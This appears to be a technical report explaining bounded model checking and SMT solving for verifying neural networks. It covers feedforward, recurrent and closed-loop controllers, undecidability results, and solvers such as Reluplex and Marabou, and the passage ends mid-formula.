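# Bounded model checking of neural networks with SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic

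## What are bounded model checking and SMT solving, and how does a neural network become a formula?

Bounded model checking (BMC) is an automatic method for checking whether a system can reach a forbidden state within a fixed number of steps. A tool writes one logical formula that describes the system's possible runs of that length and requires the run to reach the forbidden state. A second program, the solver, searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a run that reaches the forbidden state. If no such values exist, no run of that length reaches it.

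Computer scientists devised bounded model checking for digital circuits, whose state is a row of bits. A system containing a neural network is harder to check. Networks compute with real numbers, and many pass those numbers through curved functions such as the exponential, so a formula about the system mixes true-or-false choices with arithmetic. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers are programs built to handle this mixture. A "theory" defines the symbols in a formula, for instance by giving + and ≤ their usual meanings for real numbers.

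### The BMC formula

A transition system consists of a set of states and two conditions on them. I(s) holds when s is an initial state, and T(s, s′) holds when the system can move from s to s′ in one step. A third condition, U(s), holds when s is unsafe. A safety property is the claim that no run from an initial state reaches an unsafe one.

For a horizon of k steps, BMC uses one copy of the state per time step, s₀ to sₖ, and joins the conditions like this (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or"):

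I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (U(s₀) ∨ U(s₁) ∨ … ∨ U(sₖ))

Everything before the last bracket forces the values to form a real run of the system, and the last bracket requires that run to be unsafe at some step. If the solver returns SAT (satisfiable), it also returns the values of s₀ to sₖ, which an engineer can replay as a concrete failure. If it returns UNSAT, the system is safe for k steps but could still be unsafe at step k+1.

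*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives a small example in which two processes share a resource. The state has two bits, one per process, with 1 meaning that the process is using the resource. The system starts in 00. From there either process can take the resource (01 or 10) and later give it back. State 11, where both use it at once, is unsafe, but a programming error adds a step from 10 to 11. At k = 1 the formula is UNSAT, because one step from 00 leads only to 01 or 10. This result is correct, but it doesn't rule out errors in longer runs. At k = 2 the formula is SAT, and the solver returns the run 00, 10, 11.

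In practice, a tool starts with a small k and raises it until it finds a violation or the solver runs out of time or memory. If it raises k one step at a time, the first violation it finds is as short as possible, which makes it easier to understand. For a system with finitely many states, there is some k for which finding no violation within k steps proves that none exists, but on realistic designs that k is usually hard to compute or too large to reach.

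### From circuits to real numbers

*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) proposed bounded model checking as an alternative to methods based on binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a graph that represents a Boolean function in a standard form. Model checkers of the 1990s stored the whole set of reachable states as one such graph, which for some designs became too large to fit in memory. Bounded model checking instead uses a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver to look for a single bad run, so it doesn't have to store that set.

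One of their tests compared a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers step by step against a reference multiplier, one output bit at a time. The better of two BDD-based checkers took 1,741 seconds for bit 7 and exceeded a gigabyte of memory on bit 8. A SAT-based tool took 29 seconds and 3 megabytes for bit 8, and finished all sixteen bits in 1,066 seconds. The group deliberately picked examples on which BDDs do badly, so these figures don't show that BMC is better in general. The 2003 survey collects more informative comparisons from IBM, Intel and Compaq, with consistent results. BMC usually found bugs faster, but its advantage shrank for deeper bugs, and on typical hardware designs it rarely got beyond 80 steps in reasonable time.

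Chip makers adopted BMC anyway, alongside BDDs. In 2018 its inventors shared the Computer Aided Verification Award with two colleagues who had applied the method to software. According to the award citation, reproduced in TU Graz's *Bounded Model Checking* (2024), BMC made model checkers a standard tool for hardware verification.

A vehicle's speed or a neuron's output is a real-valued quantity, which is inconvenient to represent as bits. By 2002, researchers had applied BMC to timed systems, using a SAT solver extended with linear constraints over real variables. Barrett and Tinelli explain in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that the BMC formula keeps the same form, but I, T and U may now contain arithmetic, and an SMT solver replaces the SAT solver. The system may also have infinitely many states, as any system with a real-valued variable does.

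### How a SAT solver searches

SMT solvers of the most common design have a SAT solver at their core, so its search comes first. The input is a list of clauses. Each clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation (¬). Every clause has to come out true. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, illustrate the search with four clauses, written here with letters:

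(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f) ∧ (f ∨ ¬e ∨ ¬b)

Nothing forces a value at the start, so the solver guesses that a is true, a step called a decision. The clause (¬a ∨ b) can now be true only if b is true, so the solver sets b to true. This forced step is called propagation. The solver then guesses that c is true, which forces d to be true, and guesses that e is true, which forces f to be false. Every literal in (f ∨ ¬e ∨ ¬b) is now false, which is a conflict.

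Modern solvers trace the cause of a conflict before backtracking, whereas a simple search would just undo the latest guess and carry on. Here b and e together produced the conflict, and c and d did not contribute. The solver therefore adds the clause (¬b ∨ ¬e), which follows from the original four, and jumps back to the point just after it set b, discarding c and d. The new clause immediately forces e to be false. Both c and d can then be true, f can take either value, and the formula is SAT.

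The added clause blocks every later branch that would repeat the same conflict. This saves almost nothing with only four clauses, but in formulas with millions of them, such clauses are a large part of why SAT solvers can handle industrial problems. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). If a conflict arises and there is no guess left to undo, the solver returns UNSAT.

### Adding arithmetic: CDCL(T)

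The standard way to add a theory is the "lazy" one, now often called CDCL(T). (This T stands for "theory" and has no connection with the step relation. Older papers write DPLL(T), after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the ancestor of today's SAT search.) The solver first treats each arithmetic constraint as a plain Boolean variable and ignores its meaning. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses this formula:

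(x ≥ 10) ∧ (x < 0 ∨ y ≥ 0)

If p, q and r stand for the three constraints, the formula becomes p ∧ (q ∨ r). The SAT solver may first try making p and q true. A separate program, the theory solver, translates this assignment back into arithmetic and finds that x cannot be both at least 10 and below 0. The SAT solver then adds the clause (¬p ∨ ¬q) and tries making p and r true and q false. The theory solver finds values that satisfy this assignment, x = 10 and y = 0, so the formula is SAT. If the SAT solver had run out of assignments to try, the answer would have been UNSAT.

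The SAT solver handles every "or", so the theory solver only has to check whether a list of constraints can all hold at once. For linear arithmetic over the reals, the theory solver is usually a version of the simplex algorithm from optimization.

In practice, the theory solver checks partial proposals while the SAT solver is still building them, so that dead ends are abandoned early. It also tries to find a small set of conflicting constraints, because a clause that excludes a combination of four constraints rules out far more proposals than one that excludes a single proposal with thousands of constraints. It can also derive constraints that follow from the current ones, so the SAT solver doesn't have to branch on them. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that deriving all such constraints usually made their solver several orders of magnitude faster on difference logic, a simple theory whose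 constraints bound the difference between two variables.

This assumes a theory solver that can decide any list of constraints it receives. Such a solver exists for linear arithmetic. Nobody has yet proved that an algorithm can decide every case for constraints with exponentials, and no algorithm can do so for constraints with sines.

### A network as a list of constraints

A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of neurons, without loops. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. Without activation functions the whole network would collapse into a single linear formula. These three are common:

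- ReLU (rectified linear unit): ReLU(v) = max(0, v)
- sigmoid: σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), which always lies between 0 and 1
- tanh (hyperbolic tangent): tanh(v) = (eᵛ − e⁻ᵛ) / (eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ), which always lies between −1 and 1

To turn a network into a formula, one introduces a variable for each neuron's output, writes the neuron's computation as an equation, and joins the equations with "and". Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden ReLU neurons and a plain sum as its output:

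h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

Linear arithmetic has no max function, but it can express ReLU by cases. The equation for h₁ becomes

(x₁ − x₂ > 0 ⇒ h₁ = x₁ − x₂) ∧ (x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ⇒ h₁ = 0)

and the one for h₂ follows the same pattern. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then", and "if P then Q" is the same as the clause (¬P ∨ Q), so the result is in the form a solver expects. Albarghouthi points out that the formula grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. The size of the formula is therefore rarely what defeats a solver. The number of cases can be: each ReLU is either active (positive input) or inactive, and n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations.

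A typical property has the form "inputs in A give outputs in B". Checking it input by input is impossible when the inputs are real numbers, so one asks for an exception instead. Write N(x, y) for the network's equations. The property holds exactly when

A(x) ∧ N(x, y) ∧ ¬B(y)

is UNSAT, that is, when no input in A leads to an output outside B. This has the same structure as the BMC formula, with A in the place of the initial states and ¬B in the place of the unsafe ones.

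For the example network, let A require both inputs to lie between 0 and 1, and let B be y ≤ 1. The solver receives the network's equations together with the constraint y > 1, and the ReLUs give it four cases:

- Both active: x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ would both have to be positive, which is impossible.
- Only h₁ active: y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, and this clashes with y > 1.
- Only h₂ active: the same clash, with the inputs swapped.
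- Neither active: y is 0, again a clash.

The formula is UNSAT, so the property holds. Bounding the hidden neurons separately would not prove this, because each can reach 1 on its own, which gives only y ≤ 2. The case split is needed to show that they never reach 1 together. If B were y ≤ 0.9, the solver would return SAT, possibly with the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y = 1.

### Soundness and completeness

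A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if it reports a proof whenever the property holds. You can trust a "safe" result from a sound but incomplete verifier, but it will sometimes return "unknown" or raise a false alarm for a safe system.

For ReLU networks the case-by-case encoding is exact, and a solver that decides linear arithmetic makes the method sound and complete, at least for the network as a function on real numbers. Sigmoid and tanh can't be described exactly by finitely many linear pieces. Albarghouthi describes one way to approximate them, which is to enclose the curve in boxes. For inputs greater than 0 and at most 1, the encoding allows the sigmoid's output to be anything between 0.5 and 0.73, and similar boxes cover the other inputs.

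Suppose the property is that inputs above 0 and up to 0.1 give outputs of at most 0.6. This is true, since σ(0.1) is about 0.525. But the box permits an output of 0.7 at v = 0.1, so the solver returns SAT with a "violation" that the neuron can never produce. Narrower boxes would remove this false alarm but add more cases, and false alarms would return for a property that holds by a smaller margin.

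The approximation is sound only if the boxes contain the entire curve. The textbook's 0.73 is rounded down from σ(1), which is about 0.7311, so a tool that used 0.73 would leave out a real behaviour of the neuron and could "prove" something false. A sound tool has to round its bounds outward.

If the encoding is exact and the solver always returns SAT or UNSAT, BMC is sound and complete for checking whether a system is safe for k steps. It is incomplete for proving that the system is safe forever, because an UNSAT answer at a given k does not by itself rule out a violation at a later step. A tool that checked k steps and reported "safe" without stating the bound would be unsound.

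The alternative to boxes is to keep the exact sigmoid or tanh, including its exponential, in the formula and use a solver built for nonlinear arithmetic. Either way, when the network is part of a system that runs over time, its equations belong to the step relation T, and the BMC formula contains a separate copy of every neuron for each of the k steps.

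## Why does bounded checking suit networks with memory or feedback?

A feedforward network on its own maps one input to one output, so a single formula covers everything it can do and there is no horizon to choose. A horizon matters once a value from one step affects the next, either because the network has memory or because its outputs change the environment that supplies its next input.

### Where the loop sits

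A recurrent network has the memory inside it. It carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a simple class of these, known as Elman networks. With h for the hidden state, x for the input and y for the output, the definition amounts to

h(t+1) = f(W·h(t) + V·x(t) + b)
y(t+1) = g(U·h(t+1) + c)

Here W, V and U are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and f and g are activation functions. The weights are the same at every step, but the output depends on all the inputs so far, which is useful for text. One of Bollig's examples is a spam filter that processes an email word by word, then outputs a probability that it is spam.

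The network in a closed loop can be an ordinary feedforward network. It computes an action u = N(s) from the current state s of the system it controls, the system moves to a new state s′ = F(s, u), and the cycle repeats. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies an example called VerticalCAS, which helps a pilot avoid another aircraft. Once a second, one of nine small networks selects an instruction, such as "do not climb", based on the relative altitude, the climb rate and the time left before the aircraft meet. The previous instruction determines which of the nine networks is used next, so the system's memory is stored in the state s rather than in any of the networks.

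For bounded model checking, networks with memory and networks in a feedback loop differ only in what the state contains. The state is the hidden state for a recurrent network, the physical variables for a closed loop with a memoryless controller, and both when the controller is a recurrent network. "Unrolling" means joining k copies of the step relation T to turn the loop into a finite chain.

### A network with one neuron

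The smallest useful example has a single neuron and a single number as its memory:

h(0) = 0
h(t+1) = tanh(0.5·h(t) + x(t)), with each x(t) between −0.5 and 0.5

At each step the network halves its memory, adds the new input and passes the sum through tanh. Suppose a value of h above 0.65 is unsafe. For a horizon of three steps, the BMC formula is

h₀ = 0
∧ −0.5 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.5 ∧ h₁ = tanh(0.5·h₀ + x₀)
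∧ −0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5 ∧ h₂ = tanh(0.5·h₁ + x₁)
∧ −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5 ∧ h₃ = tanh(0.5·h₂ + x₂)
∧ (h₀ > 0.65 ∨ h₁ > 0.65 ∨ h₂ > 0.65 ∨ h₃ > 0.65)

This case is simple enough to solve by hand. Because tanh is an increasing function, the next value of h is largest when the current h and the input are both as large as possible. An input of 0.5 at every step therefore gives the largest reachable values:

| Step | Largest reachable h | "h exceeds 0.65" within this many steps |
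|---|---|---|
| 1 | tanh(0.5) = 0.462 | UNSAT |
| 2 | tanh(0.231 + 0.5) = 0.624 | UNSAT |
| 3 | tanh(0.312 + 0.5) = 0.671 | SAT |
| 4 | 0.683 | SAT |
| 5 | 0.687 | SAT |

At k = 3, a solver can return the inputs 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 as a violation. It could also return others, because after two inputs of 0.5, any third input of 0.464 or more violates the property.

Checking one step of this network in isolation gives the wrong answer. If the memory is fixed at its starting value of 0, the output never exceeds 0.462 and the network looks safe. If the memory can take any value that tanh can produce, the output can get close to tanh(1), or 0.762, and the check flags states that never occur. For instance, a memory of 0.9 followed by an input of 0.5 gives 0.740, but no run of this network reaches 0.9. Unrolling avoids both mistakes because each copy receives only memory values that the earlier copies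 can produce.

If the limit is 0.70 instead of 0.65, "h exceeds 0.70" is UNSAT at every k, because the largest values of h rise towards about 0.688, where a further input of 0.5 leaves h unchanged. No single bounded check can show this for all k. Proving it requires an inductive invariant.

Substituting the equations into one another gives the unrolled network as a single expression:

h₃ = tanh(0.5·tanh(0.5·tanh(x₀) + x₁) + x₂)

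This is a feedforward network with three inputs and three neurons. Its inputs arrive at different layers and its layers share the same weight, which is slightly unusual but makes no difference to a solver.

### Unrolling a recurrent controller

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, applied this idea to recurrent networks used as controllers, where there is one feedback loop inside the network and another around it. They knew of no earlier method for verifying such systems. They start from a theorem that for every ReLU recurrent network and every length n, there is a feedforward network that gives the same output on every input sequence of length n. The proof shows, layer by layer, that the hidden state after each input equals the output of the corresponding layer. This argument does not depend on ReLU, so the tanh example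 unrolls in the same way, but ReLU allows linear constraints to describe the unrolled network exactly.

A feedforward network receives its whole input at once, but the recurrent network needs one item per step, so the feedforward network must carry the later items forward until they are needed. Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In "Input on Start", the first layer multiplies every item by the weights and passes the results forward. In "Input on Demand", the network passes the raw items forward, and each layer applies the weights to the item it needs. Either way, the carried values must pass through unchanged, so an ordinary ReLU won't work for them because it would turn the negative ones into 0. Both arrangements give the same outputs but differ in size. If each item has 2 numbers and the network has 16 hidden units, Input on Start carries 16 numbers per waiting item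 and Input on Demand carries 2.

They wrote the properties in a small temporal logic, a language for statements about time, with two forms:

- XᵏC: condition C holds after exactly k steps.
- C₁ U≤ᵏ C₂: condition C₂ holds at some point within k steps, and C₁ holds until then.

The conditions are linear comparisons, possibly joined by "or". For a cart on a track, X⁵(position ≤ 10) means that the cart is at most 10 units from the start after five steps. To check XᵏC, the tool builds the constraints for all runs of length k, adds the negation of C, and looks for a solution. For the second form, the tool checks one step at a time, keeping only the runs that have not yet satisfied C₂. The property holds if no runs remain, and fails if a remaining run breaks C₁ or if any run still remains at the end.

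XᵏC covers only step k, while the BMC formula above covers every step up to k. Checking safety with Xᵏ therefore requires a separate run for each step.

The experiment used a simulated pendulum. The group trained a recurrent network with 16 hidden units to keep it upright by pushing left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum starts between 0 and π/64 radians to the right, at rest or moving slowly further right. The property was that after n steps it is not more than ε to the left of vertical, for n from 1 to 8 and four values of ε. These are the results for ε = π/10:

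| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand | Seconds, Input on Start | Seconds, Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 1,455 | 1,055 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 3,917 | 2,237 | 20.57 | 10.04 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54.30 | 31.93 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 | 0.689 |

Input on Demand was faster for every ε from four steps on, but the results were mixed at two and three steps. The thousandfold gap in the last row probably overstates its advantage. Its time rises to 32 seconds at seven steps and then falls below one second at eight, as one would expect if the property holds up to step seven and fails at step eight. Proving that no bad run exists requires an exhaustive search, whereas finding one can be quick or slow depending on where the solver searches first.

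The number of variables grows faster than the number of steps, increasing about 18-fold over eight steps even in the smaller encoding. This is because at each step the algorithm adds a new unrolling of the network over the whole history so far. Treating the hidden state as part of the system's state, as in the one-neuron formula, would add only one new copy of the network per step.

Two features of this work limit how well it applies to the systems in this report. It used Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that is either 0 or 1 encodes whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Akintunde and colleagues remark that an SMT solver could do the same job. More importantly, gravity's force on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle, which no linear constraint can express,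 so the researchers replaced the physics with a ReLU network trained to imitate it. Their answers are exact for that imitation. Keeping the sine would require a solver for nonlinear arithmetic.

### Without a bound, no method always works

Without a fixed horizon, the question of whether these systems ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Akintunde and colleagues proved this in 2020 for feedforward ReLU controllers. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) gives the full proof.

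The proof shows that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine works on an unlimited tape of symbols, one cell at a time. The construction stores the tape to the left of the current cell as the digits of one real number and the tape to the right as the digits of another. If the left part is 0.21, for example, the nearest cell contains 2 and the next one 1. To write a 1 and move right, the system adds 1 and divides by ten, which gives 0.121. To move left, it multiplies 0.21 by ten and subtracts the leading 2, which gives 0.1. Piecewise-linear functions can perform these steps on the numbers involved, and ReLU networks can compute such functions. An algorithm that could always determine whether the system reaches a given state could therefore also determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that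 no algorithm can do this.

The environments in these papers are "non-deterministic", meaning that several next states may be possible. In VerticalCAS, for instance, the pilot may respond to an instruction with any of three accelerations. The undecidability holds even when each action has exactly one result. It also holds if the environment does all the computing while the controller outputs a constant, or if the controller does all the computing while the environment only copies the controller's output into the next state. In the second case, a memoryless network in a loop has the full power of a recurrent one.

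Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that a finite recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, in time proportional to the machine's running time. Their activation function leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and sets lower values to 0 and higher values to 1, which two ReLUs can reproduce. By their count, 1,058 neurons are enough to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program, and later constructions reduced the number to 25. It is therefore undecidable whether a particular neuron in such a network ever takes the value 0. The question becomes decidable if every neuron outputs only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states.

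Siegelmann and Sontag's proof fixes the starting state and the input, but verification usually has to cover all possible inputs. Bollig addresses this case by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU recurrent network with a sigmoid output, whether some input string of any length makes the output reach one half. He concludes that most interesting verification tasks for recurrent networks are also undecidable, and that progress depends on restricting the problem.

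These theorems concern whole classes of systems, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, as the one-neuron example is. But they rule out a tool that accepts any ReLU controller and always finishes with a correct answer about the system's behavior over all time.

Bounding the number of steps is one way to restore decidability. Akintunde and colleagues work with a bounded version of CTL (computation tree logic), which can express that a condition holds after k steps on every possible branch, or on at least one. These operators can be nested, for example to say that whatever happens in the first step, some second step leads to safety. Checking such properties is possible but computationally demanding. The problem is in coNExpTime, which roughly means that a computer given the right evidence can confirm a violation in exponential time. It is also PSpace-hard, which means it is at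 least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Much of this difficulty comes from combining conditions on "every branch" with conditions on "some branch". For plain safety within k steps, a violation can be shown with one starting state and one run, which a computer can check quickly. This makes the problem coNP-complete, like checking a ReLU network for a single step. The loop therefore doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class, although every known method can still take exponential time and a longer horizon makes the formula bigger.

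Recent work on state-space models shows the same pattern. These models process sequences, as recurrent networks do, but each layer updates its hidden state by a linear rule and leaves the nonlinear part to a feedforward network. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied whether some input sequence makes such a model accept, which is undecidable in general. If the input length is limited, the problem is NP-complete when the limit is written in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 symbols to write. In binary, 20 digits are enough to allow a million steps, and the known upper bound rises to nondeterministic exponential time (NEXPTIME).

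They also examined a restriction closer to real hardware, in which each number has a fixed number of bits. The model then has finitely many states. If it passes through the same state twice while reading an input it accepts, one can cut out the part of the input in between and the model will still accept. So if the model accepts any input, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and the problem is decidable without any limit on the length. For the main type of model they considered, whose update rule can depend on the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

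The digit trick in the undecidability proofs fails on such hardware, because a value with a fixed number of bits can't store an unlimited tape. A bounded check with a large enough horizon would therefore settle whether the network is always safe, as it does for circuits, but the horizon needed is far too large in practice. If h in the one-neuron network were a 32-bit number, the same cutting argument would give a limit of about 4.3 billion steps.

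### What the bound gives in practice, and what it costs

Some tasks have a known maximum number of steps, or horizon. Albarghouthi points out that the loop in a recurrent network is simple in programming terms, because the length of the input fixes the number of iterations before the network runs. A network that classifies sentences of up to 20 words takes at most 20 steps, and a controller whose task ends after a set time also has a limited number of steps. In these cases, UNSAT at the full horizon means that no run violates the property, at least for the system as the formula describes it.

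Bounded checking also helps by returning a concrete run with each violation. For three steps and ε = π/70, Akintunde and colleagues' tool returned a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest. The controller pushes left at all three steps without correcting, and the pendulum ends 0.046 radians to the left, just past the limit of 0.045. From this run, the group could see what was wrong with the controller, and they suggest retraining it and checking again.

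Many failures may also occur early, which would make short horizons worth checking even for systems that run indefinitely. Akintunde and colleagues give this as a main reason for their bounded logic, but they base it on experience with bounded model checking elsewhere, mostly in hardware. Their VerticalCAS results are consistent with it. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below the pilot's, and a vertical distance of 100 feet or less is unsafe. If the pilot's aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second, the distance can be 98 feet after three seconds, even though the system issues a climb advisory each time. At 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stays safe. But this is a single scenario chosen for its risk, so it is weak evidence about neural controllers in general.

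The same scenario shows why checking every step matters. At 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft is in the unsafe zone for four steps and then recovers, so checking only its final position could miss the danger.

How many steps a tool can check depends heavily on the encoding. In 2020, the version that put everything into one problem failed to finish four steps in two hours at the safe descent rate. In 2021, Akintunde and colleagues reported checking ten steps in 0.48 seconds, using a newer version of Gurobi and, more importantly, much tighter limits on the range of each variable. But at 43.5 feet per second, none of their three methods finished ten steps within an hour.

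Unrolling makes the problem larger. In the 2020 encoding, each further second of flight added about 3,800 constraints. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020), unrolling a recurrent network with n memory units to check a property over t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes. A network with 100 units over 20 steps gains 19 × 100 = 1,900 nodes, for a total of 2,000. If these are ReLUs, there are up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for a single step. Solvers avoid nearly all of these combinations in practice, but the worst case is exponential, and some speech applications involve hundreds of steps. Jacoby and colleagues therefore consider unrolling suitable only for small networks and short inputs.

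Unrolling a network copies it once for each time step, which can be wasteful. In one example, a single ReLU neuron adds each new input to its memory, the inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. Unrolling makes five copies of the network. But each step can raise the output by at most 3, so after five steps it is at most 15, and one invariant about a single step replaces all the copies.

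## How does nonlinear arithmetic differ from linear arithmetic for a solver?

A linear constraint multiplies each variable by a fixed number, adds the results and compares the total with a constant. Solvers can check a list of linear constraints quickly and exactly. If the constraints also multiply variables together, checking them can take far longer. If they contain functions such as exp or sin, no known method is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer.

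### Checking one combination of cases

Once a solver has set every ReLU to active or inactive, only linear constraints remain, and the simplex algorithm decides whether they can all hold at once.

Simplex stores a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable, along with a table of equations. Each equation gives one variable as a weighted sum of others. Simplex can change the right-hand variables directly, and it calculates the left-hand ones from them. If a left-hand variable is out of bounds, simplex finds a variable on the right-hand side of its equation that has room to move in a direction that helps. It rearranges the equation to swap the two, which is called pivoting, and then moves the out-of-bounds variable back to its bound. This may push another variable out of bounds, so the process repeats. It ends with SAT when every variable is within its bounds, or with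 UNSAT when a variable is out of bounds and nothing in its equation can move to correct it.

One such check is fast, but the number of combinations makes the full problem slow. Bollig notes that linear programming can verify simple linear properties in polynomial time if a network has no activation functions.

### Delaying the case splits

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends simplex so that it doesn't have to choose a case for every neuron in advance. Each neuron gets two variables, b for its input and f for its output. Simplex already allows a variable to violate its bounds temporarily. Reluplex also allows f to differ from ReLU(b) temporarily and repairs the mismatch later. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

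Their worked example has one input x and two hidden neurons:

b₁ = x, f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
b₂ = −x, f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
y = f₁ + f₂

The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and fixes one problem at a time:

| x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Problem to fix next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
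| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from f₁ + f₂ |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ differs from ReLU(b₁) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ differs from x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ differs from −x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none, so the answer is SAT |

Reluplex finds the solution without splitting either neuron, whereas a solver that split eagerly could have had four cases to try.

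Reluplex also tightens bounds as it runs, which can settle UNSAT queries. Suppose x is at most 0.4. Then b₁ and f₁ are at most 0.4. Because b₂ is never positive, f₂ is 0, so y is at most 0.4 and can't reach 0.5. Reluplex shows this, again, without a split. In larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening fixed all the others.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi solved three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSAT two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none. All eight queries were satisfiable, so this comparison measures how fast the tools find solutions, not how fast they prove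 that none exist. The other four SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, while Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but can introduce rounding errors.

Proofs took longer. One property limits the score the network gives to the advisory "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs needed about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations possible for a single network.

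Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, found another way to avoid splits. If a ReLU's input c lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output d satisfies three linear constraints:

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, d ≤ u·(c − l)/(u − l)

Linear inequalities describe a triangle that contains both pieces of the ReLU. Before each new guess by the SAT solver, a linear programming solver checks whether this looser version of the network's constraints still has a solution. If it has none, neither do the exact constraints.

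In the first section's example, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the triangles are strong enough to prove the property without any of the four cases used earlier. Let c = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. The triangles give h₁ ≤ (c + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − c)/2, and adding the two gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, combines these ideas. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that still splits cases only when necessary but no longer uses the original repair procedure by default. Its replacement, DeepSoI, sums the violations of all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. If that fails, Marabou splits the neuron that it estimates has the greatest effect on the total. It also recomputes bounds through the whole network at each new point in the search.

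UNSAT answers are also easy to check in linear arithmetic. When linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, much as adding the two triangle bounds above contradicts y > 1. Marabou can record such a sum for every case it rules out, and a separate program can then check the proof.

### What breaks linearity

Sigmoid and tanh bring exponentials into the formula. In the one-neuron network, the first step is h₁ = tanh(0.5·h₀ + x₀). Written with an exponential and without a fraction, it becomes

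z = 0.5·h₀ + x₀
h₁·(e²ᶻ + 1) = e²ᶻ − 1

The first line is linear. The second contains an exponential and multiplies it by a variable.

Many recurrent networks also multiply their own signals. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network carries two lists of numbers from step to step, a hidden state h and a cell state c. It controls them with "gates", which are values between 0 and 1:

forget gate: f = σ(W₁·h(t) + V₁·x(t) + b₁)
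input gate: i = σ(W₂·h(t) + V₂·x(t) + b₂)
output gate: o = σ(W₃·h(t) + V₃·x(t) + b₃)
new content: g = tanh(W₄·h(t) + V₄·x(t) + b₄)
c(t+1) = f·c(t) + i·g
h(t+1) = o·tanh(c(t+1))

The W's and V's are tables of weights, and the products in the last two lines multiply the lists entry by entry. A forget gate of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old cell value. Because the gate depends on the input, f·c(t) is a product of two variables, and would still be one if piecewise-linear functions replaced every sigmoid and tanh. Each cell adds five curved functions and three products per step, so unrolling 100 cells over 20 steps gives 10,000 curved functions and 6,000 products.

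In a closed loop, the controlled system (the "plant") can be nonlinear too. For a car with position (x, y), speed v and heading θ, with τ for the length of a time step and u for the network's steering command, a simple model is

x′ = x + τ·v·cos θ
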